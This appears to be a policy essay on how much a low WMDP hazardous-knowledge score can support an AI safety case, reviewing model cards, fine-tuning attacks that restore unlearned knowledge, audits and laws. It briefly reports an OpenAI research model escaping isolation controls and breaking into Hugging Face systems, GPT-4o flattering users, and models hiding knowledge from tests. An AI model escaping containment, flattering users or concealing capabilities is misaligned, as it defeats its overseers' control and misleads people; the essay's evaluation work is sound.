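| A model that fails WMDP can't give serious help in any of these ways | Breaks if the model has other useful skills or users can supply the facts | Breaks for the same reasons |
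| The model fails WMDP | Holds if the margin, format and refusals are in order | Holds on the same terms |
| It still fails after serious efforts to bring out the knowledge | Breaks for most unlearned models, though customers may be unable to exploit this | Breaks for most unlearned models, and anyone can exploit it |
| It will go on failing for as long as people use it | Holds while the weights are secure and the developer controls fine-tuning | Breaks unless recovery costs more than likely attackers can spend |
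| The testers were about as resourceful as the attackers will be | Plausible for novices, and testing can continue after release | Weakens over time, as attackers try new methods on the same weights |

The claim that failing WMDP rules out serious help is weak for both kinds of release. For a capable model, the developer would need to replace it with a claim about practical tasks.

The claim that testing brought out the model's knowledge depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort by testers may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated ones, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work yields little. Even then, testing may miss some of the model's knowledge. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can fail because there are too few examples, the training goes wrong,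 or the model could do the task in a way the examples don't demonstrate.

Unlearning causes a further problem when the weights are published. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues class it as a control argument, alongside monitoring and isolation, rather than an inability argument. A control argument requires secure weights, and published weights are not secure. A developer that publishes an unlearned model and calls this an inability case is therefore relying on a control argument whose conditions the release has broken. It can still argue that the knowledge is hard to recover, but it needs evidence of how hard.

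Even a case without an obvious break can be weak. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the six claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If only one claim could ever fail at a time, it is 70%. Becoming completely certain of the score would raise the first figure by only about four points and the second by five. (A false claim doesn't mean that the model is dangerous, only that this case hasn't shown it to be safe.)

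### Where the score fits in a case built on safeguards

Once tests confirm that a model can give dangerous help, its developer can no longer base a safety case on the model's inability to do so. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from this point and describes a hypothetical developer that wants to show that the expected large-scale harm from its AI assistant stays below a set threshold.

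The developer pays a group of testers to get past the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. It then estimates the risk with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. The estimates combine an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time with the time that novices would be willing to spend. The risk added by the release is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

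A lack of hazardous knowledge would lower the estimate for the unprotected assistant, since an attacker who got past the filters would need more time for the same chance of success. This is most valuable when the filters suddenly stop working. The example case gives the developer a month to notice rising risk and correct it, so it needs an upper limit on the harm that could happen in that time, and that limit can be lower if the model has less hazardous knowledge.

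But the developer can't put a WMDP percentage straight into the calculation, which takes attackers' time as its input. A fall from 70% to 30% might delay an attacker by months, or only by an afternoon of looking things up. Trials with novices, or at least practical tests with the relevant papers supplied, come much closer to measuring that time.

The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000. A developer worried about a trained virologist would need a separate safety case, in which the missing facts might matter much less.

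### How much a low score should change a reviewer's mind

Goemans and colleagues treat claims as either true or false, but suggest that assigning them probabilities might be more accurate. They also warn that tying test results to a numerical risk threshold would imply more rigour than current methods have. The probabilities below are invented to help compare kinds of evidence and don't describe any real model.

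A reviewer begins with some odds that the knowledge is missing and updates them with each result:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the knowledge is missing ÷ chance of the result if the model has it).

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the result is equally likely either way, so seeing it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Suppose nobody has filtered a model or trained it to do badly on hazardous subjects. Its chance of a low score might be 0.95 if it is incapable and 0.05 if it is capable, since a mistake in the set-up could lower a capable model's score. A low score is then 19 times as likely if the model is incapable, so a reviewer who started at even odds should be 95% confident that it is incapable after seeing one.

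Now suppose that the developer trained the model against the test, for example by unlearning the papers behind the questions. The chance of a low score is 0.95 if the knowledge is gone and 0.90 if it is only suppressed, because the training lowers the score in both cases. The ratio is about 1.06, so the reviewer's confidence that the knowledge is gone rises from 50% to 51%. The score is almost no evidence that the unlearning worked, even if it worked perfectly.

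A fine-tuning test is much more informative. The model passes if serious fine-tuning fails to restore its score. Suppose the chance of passing is 0.80 if the knowledge is gone and 0.05 if it is suppressed. A pass is then 16 times as likely if the knowledge is gone, so it raises the reviewer's confidence that the knowledge is gone from 51% to about 94%. A failure lowers that confidence to about 18% rather than zero, because the fine-tuning might have taught the model the material from scratch.

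The table shows how the reviewer's final confidence depends on these assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Untouched model, low score | Model trained against the test, low score | Same model, fine-tuning test also passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 51% | 94% |
| Reviewer starts at 10% instead of 50% | 68% | 10% | 65% |
| Reviewer starts at 90% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Capable untouched model scores low with probability 0.20, not 0.05 | 83% | – | – |
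| Model with suppressed knowledge scores low with probability 0.50, not 0.90 | – | 66% | 97% |
| Model with suppressed knowledge passes the fine-tuning test with probability 0.40, not 0.05 | – | 51% | 68% |
| Model without the knowledge passes the fine-tuning test with probability 0.50, not 0.80 | – | 51% | 91% |

A test's value depends most on how often a model that has the knowledge passes anyway. If a weak attack lets 40% of such models pass, the reviewer's confidence drops from 94% to 68%. Making the test harder for models that lack the knowledge lowers confidence by only three points. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on a stronger attack, even if some models without the knowledge then fail.

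The starting odds matter just as much, and even odds are probably too high for an unlearned model. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, unlearning clearly lowered the scores of five working Llama models, and all five returned to roughly their original scores after a short attack. A reviewer who starts at 10% because of this result would be only 65% confident after the model passed a fine-tuning test.

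A reviewer may also have good reason to doubt at the start that an untouched model lacks hazardous knowledge. Suppose a large one does well on university biology, and the reviewer sees only a 5% chance that it knows no virology. If a low score then raises that chance to 50%, the sensible next step would be to look for a mistake in the test.

Data filtering falls between these examples. A low score is better evidence of missing knowledge after filtering than after unlearning, because filtering doesn't train the model to withhold answers. But if the developer built the filter from the same papers as the exam, the score is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of hazardous biology outside those papers.

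How much confidence is enough depends on the harm in question. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If a reviewer is 95% sure that a model lacks the knowledge, there is still a 5% chance that the model has it. Meeting the 0.1% threshold then requires other evidence that a catastrophe would be at most 2% likely if the model did have the knowledge, assuming that a model without it poses no risk. So even the best result in this example can't support such a threshold alone.

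### Several tests with the same weakness

Developers often report several low scores. Multiplying the ratios together is valid only if the tests would give wrong results for unrelated reasons.

Suppose a model without hazardous knowledge always passes a test, and a model with suppressed knowledge passes 20% of the time. A reviewer who starts at even odds would be 83% confident after one pass that the model lacks the knowledge. If three such tests are independent, a model with suppressed knowledge would pass all of them only 0.8% of the time, so three passes would raise the reviewer's confidence above 99%.

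But suppose most of those mistaken passes have a common cause. In 15% of cases, the model hides its knowledge in a way that none of the three tests can detect. It then passes all of them, so three passes justify only about 87% confidence. A hundred more tests with the same blind spot would add almost nothing. A single test without it would add more, since passing one test with the blind spot and one without it would give the reviewer 96% confidence.

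Tests of an unlearned model can easily share a weakness. RMU scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, so the full biology part, the robust version and a set of written virology questions may all produce low scores for the same reason. If so, the three results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Adding questions reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove the shared weakness.

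Even fine-tuning tests can provide overlapping evidence. Twenty runs with different learning rates protect against a badly chosen learning rate, but if they all train on the papers behind WMDP, they provide little evidence about other hazardous biology. A fine-tuning attack with newly collected text, or practical tasks written by people who have never seen the benchmark, would add more.

The people making a safety case can also have blind spots. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and that the decision-makers read both. They cite the inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on what could fail. For a low score, the outside experts could begin by asking what, other than a lack of hazardous knowledge, would have produced it.

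### What should reopen the case

A safety case can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. Goemans and colleagues propose attaching a protocol for revising the case when circumstances change and another for taking the system offline in an emergency. They warn that this may not be enough, because harm could happen faster than anyone notices it and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose that auditors monitor the case continuously and revoke approval if new evidence undermines it.

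For a case that uses a low score, at least four kinds of event should lead to a review:

- **New elicitation methods.** If someone finds a prompt or fine-tuning method that gets much more out of similar models, the developer should repeat its tests with that method. A successful attack on another model with the same safeguard should have the same effect. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards and developer forums, though some people keep their improvements secret.
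- **Added tools.** A search engine or specialised software can make up for missing facts. The WMDP score without tools won't change, so the developer has to repeat the practical tests.
- **Cheaper compute.** If prices halve every year, a fine-tuning attack that costs $10,000 on the day of release costs $1,250 three years later. The case should state the recovery cost at which it no longer holds. This matters mainly for published or stolen weights.
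- **Published weights.** A developer that publishes the weights of a model it had offered only as a closed service needs a new case. If it merely starts letting customers fine-tune the model, it needs new tests.

A single incident can also overturn a premise on which several decisions depend. In July 2026, in a case unrelated to hazardous-knowledge scores, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to isolate it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and tightened its requirements for training, testing and release.

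Regular reviews can catch gradual changes that no single event reveals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests among the features that developers' policies share, with testing during training, before release and after release as examples.

A developer's options after a review depend on how it released the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

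A developer that publishes weights therefore has to allow for later events before release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the model is far from dangerous, not just below the threshold. For a low score, that means attacking the model with more compute and better tools than today's likely attackers have, and publishing the weights only if the model still falls well below the threshold.

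## What model cards say and what regulators can ask for

Developers seldom argue openly from a low WMDP score in their model cards. The table covers seven models whose developers published safety results between March 2025 and August 2026. All five models with WMDP scores did far better than chance. Google called Gemma 3's weapons-related knowledge low but published no figure.

| Model | Release | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Developer's conclusion |
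|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | 87% | 83% | 79% | Low risk with safeguards in place |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | Closed | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% | Below xAI's safety thresholds |
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | Closed | 84% | 66% | – | Safe for public release |
| Nova 2.0 Lite (Amazon) | Closed | About 82% | 71% | – | Below Amazon's threshold, with extra radiological safeguards |
| Code World Model (Meta) | Open weights | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% | No frontier risk beyond that of existing models |
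| Gemma 3 (Google) | Open weights | – | – | – | Low knowledge, negligible effect on overall risk |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Open weights | – | – | – | Few violations of safety policy |

### xAI's scores and its missing threshold

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives results for two versions of the model, one that businesses connect to their own software and one on the consumer website. With safeguards removed, they scored 87% and 88% on WMDP's biology questions. xAI comments that a high score means the model is more capable of enabling weapons development, but "not necessarily increased risk".

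That is reasonable as long as something else keeps the risk down. xAI added narrow filters against biological and chemical weapons to its products because of Grok 4's strong results in biology and chemistry. Its conclusion that the model poses a low risk depends on such safeguards. xAI used the score as Li and colleagues had proposed for WMDP, adding protection in response to a high result.

The card has no margins of error, which matters for its results on the text-only questions of the VCT, the test of practical virology. The business version scored 60% and the website version 71%. With about 100 questions, the margin of error on that 11-point gap is about 13 points if we treat the two results as independent, so the versions may not differ.

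A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported even higher scores on all three parts of WMDP, again with production safeguards off. The model also scored 67.4% on the VCT, about three times the expert average. Yet xAI writes that Grok 4.6 is "below the FAIF safety thresholds" on dual-use knowledge, referring to its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and takes this as a sign that the model would give limited help to someone already trained.

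Readers can't check this claim because the framework in force at the time, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026, effective 30 June), has no numerical threshold. In it, xAI promises to review "risk tiers" for each category of risk but doesn't define the tiers, and it makes the final decision by an overall judgement of the evidence. Nobody outside xAI therefore knows what would exceed the threshold if a score of 90% on WMDP's biology questions doesn't.

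The previous version did contain a numerical limit. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, lists WMDP and the VCT among its benchmarks but sets no limit for either. Instead, it requires xAI's system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry set. Because this measures refusals, a model capable of answering every WMDP question correctly could still meet the limit.

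Grok 4.6 would probably meet the limit of 1 in 20. The model refused every dangerous question in xAI's internal biology and chemistry sets. On another internal set, of the most sensitive dual-use biology questions, it failed to refuse 9.3%, or nearly 1 in 10. That isn't a breach, because those questions aren't malicious and xAI ran them without its production safeguards. But it shows how much the limit depends on the choice of questions and on which safeguards are running.

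The number of restricted questions also matters, and neither the framework nor the card gives it. A system that answers 5% of such questions would still refuse 20 in a row about 36% of the time. To rule out an answer rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a test would need at least 59 questions, and the system would have to refuse all of them.

xAI's claim about trained users also needs more support. Trained virologists do the kind of troubleshooting that the VCT tests, and Grok 4.6 does much better on it than they do. The model might still add little to what they can achieve in a laboratory, but the card contains no trial that would show this.

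In cybersecurity, the new model improved on Grok 4.5 by more points on the knowledge test than on the practical tests. It scored 7 points higher on WMDP's questions, 4.6 points higher on a test of attacking web applications, and less than one point higher on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software flaws.

### Amazon's wider evidence

A model crosses Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public sources and lets a non-expert reliably make and deploy such a weapon. A knowledge score can't show whether a non-expert could do this with the model's help, so Amazon also uses expert reviews and uplift studies.

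*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 84% on WMDP's biology questions. It also describes a review by an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, which gave the model 120 biology prompts, none of which appeared word for word in WMDP. The model refused 17% of them and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

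Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. That finding is more informative than the WMDP score and much less reassuring than Amazon's headline claim that the model is "safe for public release". Krishna and colleagues themselves describe the analysis as limited and exploratory.

The introduction also claims that external reviewers agree the model is safe to release. METR, one of the two reviewers, looked only at whether the model could automate AI research. The introduction would have been more accurate if it had named each reviewer and the question it answered.

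Some of the results also mix what the model can do with what its filters allow. In one hacking challenge, a content filter stopped the model before it could finish an attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that caution learned in training explains several other failures. If they are right, the low success rate understates what the model could do without safeguards. METR found that filters had also been running during some of the AI research scenarios, and advised Amazon to repeat some of the tests with the filters off.

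Amazon's next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), had stronger evidence from an independent study with nearly 800 participants. As in the study by Gupta and colleagues, the model improved radiological attack plans. Amazon strengthened its safeguards for that subject and judged the model below the overall threshold.

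The knowledge scores hardly changed from Nova Premier to Nova 2.0 Lite. On WMDP, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 2 points lower on biology and 5 points higher on chemistry, both within the margin of error. On the VCT, the two models' scores differed by one point.

Krishna and colleagues write that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear plans confirm that Amazon's safety systems work. This suggests that participants used the model with its safeguards on. If so, the study supports a claim about the service Amazon sells, but provides little evidence about what someone could do with the weights.

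### Open models with less to show

Google tested Gemma 3, a family of open models, with an internal set of multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a separate set on chemical hazards. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the models' knowledge in these areas as "low". *Gemma 2* (2024) drew nearly the same conclusion about the previous generation. Neither report gives a score, the number of questions or a definition of "low".

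Other tests make the word "low" hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B Instruct, one of the smaller models in the family, scored 63.9% on WMDP's biology questions. Corrected for guessing, that corresponds to knowing about half the answers. Google's questions may have been harder or closer to actual weapons, in which case both results could be right. But a reader who saw only "low" would probably not expect one of the smaller Gemma 3 models to score that high on WMDP.

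In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report on its closed models, Google says it uses such questions because they test information it considers "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. If Google is right, a low score would be reassuring if users couldn't supply the missing information themselves.

Google gave two other reasons for releasing Gemma 3. One was that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about a weaker one. This makes sense for raw capability, but not if the stronger model is safe only because its developer runs filters around it. The other was that more powerful open models were already available, so the release would have a negligible effect. This marginal-risk argument would have been easier to judge if Google had published scores for Gemma 3 and competing models side by side.

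The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no result for weapons-related knowledge. Google tested the models without safety filters and found few violations of its policies, which cover dangerous instructions among other things. These tests mostly show how the models respond to unsuitable requests. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page, the release also includes pre-trained versions, which haven't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Good behaviour in the finished versions is little evidence of what someone could do with the pre-trained ones.

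Google covers severe risks in more detail for its closed models than for its open ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on risks such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Google may have run similar tests on Gemma 4, since it refers to its commitments under the same framework, but the Gemma 4 technical report doesn't include them. Gemma should get the more detailed report, because Google can't withdraw it after release as it can Gemini.

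Meta published far more about its open Code World Model (CWM). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* includes margins of error, refusal rates, test settings, practical tasks and comparisons with three other open models. Meta tried several prompts and reported the best result in each area. It released the weights after finding that CWM generally performed no better than the other models on tests of hazardous capability.

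However, Meta assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models, so it didn't test malicious fine-tuning. This is a serious gap in an open release, because one expert could fine-tune the model and share it with others. An attacker could fine-tune the comparison models too, but Meta doesn't know whether CWM would improve more.

### A template for reporting a low score

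A developer can avoid most of these problems by adding a few lines to the card, which should also state the version tested. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports tests on a "near-final release checkpoint", a slightly earlier version than the one released. For Grok 4.6, xAI tested the final version unless stated otherwise, and it listed the corrections it made to the card five days after publication.

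The last column of the template describes a hypothetical model whose developer filtered virology out of the training text and offers the model only as a service.

| Line | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The version tested, the version released and the test date | Version 1.2, the one on sale, tested 3–7 November |
| Safeguards | Which filters and refusals were on | All off |
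| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, number of attempts and how the developer chose the result to report | Best of five prompts, no tools |
| Targeted training | Any filtering, unlearning or other training on the tested subject, and its overlap with the test | Filter removed virology papers, including those behind WMDP |
| Score and margin | Number and format of questions, 95% margin, and score on harmless questions from the same field | 27% ± 2.4 points on 1,273 four-option questions; 81% on university biology |
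| Fine-tuning result | Best score after an attack, the attacker's resources, and the result for a version without the safeguard | 45% after the best of 20 runs on 300 million tokens; unfiltered twin 70% |
| Access covered | The kinds of release and use to which the result applies | Hosted service without customer fine-tuning |

The developer might be tempted to summarise this as follows:

> The model scored 27% on WMDP, so it lacks the knowledge needed to help anyone build a biological weapon.

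The results in the table support a narrower statement:

> With filters and refusals off, version 1.2 answered 27% (±2.4 points) of WMDP's biology questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Customers who cannot fine-tune the model are therefore unlikely to get much of the tested biology from it unless they supply the material themselves.

The new version doesn't mention weapons because the developer hasn't tested whether the model can give practical help. If the model also did badly on laboratory troubleshooting with the relevant papers supplied, the developer could add a sentence saying so. The filter removed the papers behind WMDP, so the new version covers only "the tested biology".

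If the developer later wanted to publish the weights, the 45% score after the attack would matter most. The card should then begin with that score, the unfiltered twin's 70% and the resources the attack needed, and mention 27% as the score before any modification.

A full description of the attack might help someone repeat it, so the developer can publish the score and the budget but show the exact data and settings only to an auditor. Under its December 2025 framework, xAI may similarly redact what it publishes and give full versions to vetted testers or government agencies.

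### What the law requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. xAI quotes the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, among other ways.

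The definition is about assistance, so a WMDP score alone can't show whether a model poses such a risk. The Act also excludes risks from information that people can find in a substantially similar form outside AI models. WMDP largely tests knowledge of published science, so its score is even less direct evidence of the risks the law covers.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If they materially change their framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A regulator could therefore ask xAI why it removed its limit of 1 in 20 between December and June.

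The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that exaggerates what a low score shows could therefore violate this rule, although the exception would protect many honest mistakes. The template gives a developer a simple way to show that its statement was reasonable.

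New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A small company or university laboratory that publishes an open model would fall below the $500 million threshold, even if its model were easy to make dangerous.

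### Powers to check a claim or stop a release

Publication lets outsiders compare a developer's claims with its evidence, but they can't see evidence that the developer leaves out. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

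Developers can produce new models much faster than the yearly audit cycle. xAI published its Grok 4.6 card in August 2026, and SecureBio was already testing Grok 4.7 in early October. Auditors will therefore have to examine a developer's general testing process, then check a few releases in detail. An audit may also come too late to prevent a bad release, because the annual requirement doesn't make developers get approval before releasing each model.

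The European Union has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

These powers are much more useful for a closed service than for open weights, because a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. For open weights, a regulator therefore has to see the fine-tuning results before the developer releases the weights.

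The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter asks them to bring out a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, using methods that include fine-tuning. This may be the most useful provision for judging a low score, because a developer can't satisfy it by trying a few prompts if attackers will be able to fine-tune the model.

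Under the chapter, a developer's protections should also suit the way it releases the model. xAI follows the chapter in its June 2026 framework, promising to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy". It also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and mentions uplift studies and adversarial testing alongside question sets. A regulator could ask to see the result of each step. For a model with published weights, it could also ask which protections would still work after someone downloads the model.

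### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can do more than read the card. The most useful kind of access would include the model without its safeguards, the version from before any unlearning, and the full record of tests. With that access, an auditor could ask:

- **What result would have delayed the release?** The developer should have written this down before the test and be able to produce the dated document. If no result would have changed the decision, the test wasn't evidence for it.
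- **Which tests are missing from the card?** A developer that ran ten tests and published the three lowest scores has given a misleading picture, even if every number is correct.
- **How does the model do on questions the developer has never seen?** The auditor can commission a small set from specialists who haven't worked on the model. A safeguard tuned to WMDP may fail on them.
- **What did the model actually write?** A sample of replies will show whether the tester counted refusals as wrong answers, and whether the model gave useful help after appearing to refuse.
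- **Did the training text include the test, or did the filter use it?** Copies of the questions in the training text can raise the score, and a filter built from the papers behind them can lower it.
- **Who chose the budget for the fine-tuning attack?** The auditor should ask which real attackers could afford more, and repeat at least one run with different data.
- **What will customers be able to do that the testers couldn't?** Search tools, customer fine-tuning or a later release of the weights could each make the result irrelevant.

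The auditor also needs to be independent enough to publish unwelcome findings. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review. A law requiring audits could give the auditor the right to publish its conclusions, with technical details removed where they would help an attacker.

### Should the law set a maximum score?

A lawmaker might want something simpler, such as a rule that no developer may release a model scoring above 80% on WMDP's biology questions. There are good arguments for a fixed limit. Anyone with access to the model could check it easily, all developers would face the same limit, and none could change it after seeing a disappointing result. The limit would also be public. xAI claims to be below a threshold that it hasn't published, so outsiders can do little to check the claim.

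A model with a high score, such as 85% correct, almost certainly knows a good deal of the biology, unless it memorised the answers.

But models with almost the same score can differ greatly in how much practical help they offer. The first two rows of the table come from Meta and the last from xAI.

| Model | WMDP biology | VCT, text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% |
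| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4, business version | 87% | 60% |

Meta and xAI may have run the VCT differently, but that is unlikely to explain all of a 33-point gap. A limit on the WMDP score would not separate these three models. In cybersecurity, models with higher WMDP scores may even perform worse. Among the four models that Meta compared, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP score and solved the fewest hacking challenges, 7 out of 40, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest score and solved the most, 11. With so few challenges, the difference could be due to chance, but these results don't support a rule based on the WMDP score.

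Any exact limit would also produce arbitrary results for models that score close to it. CWM scored 78.1% on the biology questions, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so its range extends just past 80%. Under an 80% limit, chance or a slightly different prompt could determine whether its release was legal.

The most important objection is that a limit on the score would reward developers for lowering it in whatever way is easiest. With an unlearning method such as RMU, a developer could comply with the law in an afternoon and publish weights that were hardly any safer. Changing the question format would be even easier, unless the law also specified the format. Regulators would also have to replace the questions regularly, but a limit written into a statute is slow to change.

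Lawmakers could specify the harm instead, as California does in its definition of catastrophic risk. This is closer to what people care about, but it leaves more to judgement, so two developers with the same evidence might reach different conclusions.

A score would work better in law as a trigger for further testing than as a limit on release. If a model scored above a level set in guidance, the developer would have to test how much practical help it gives and, before publishing the weights, carry out a serious fine-tuning attack. If the model scored below that level, the developer could skip these tests only if they had done nothing to lower the score and it stayed low after a basic fine-tuning run. This rule would work because high scores are hard to fake, and developers would have little reason to fake low ones.

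The trigger would apply to many harmless models. A threshold of 60% on the biology questions, for example, would require extra tests even for a model as small as Llama-3.2-3B. The regulator could allow a shorter set of tests for models clearly weaker than those people can already download. It would then also have to keep an absolute limit on how much practical help a model can give, since small increases can add up.
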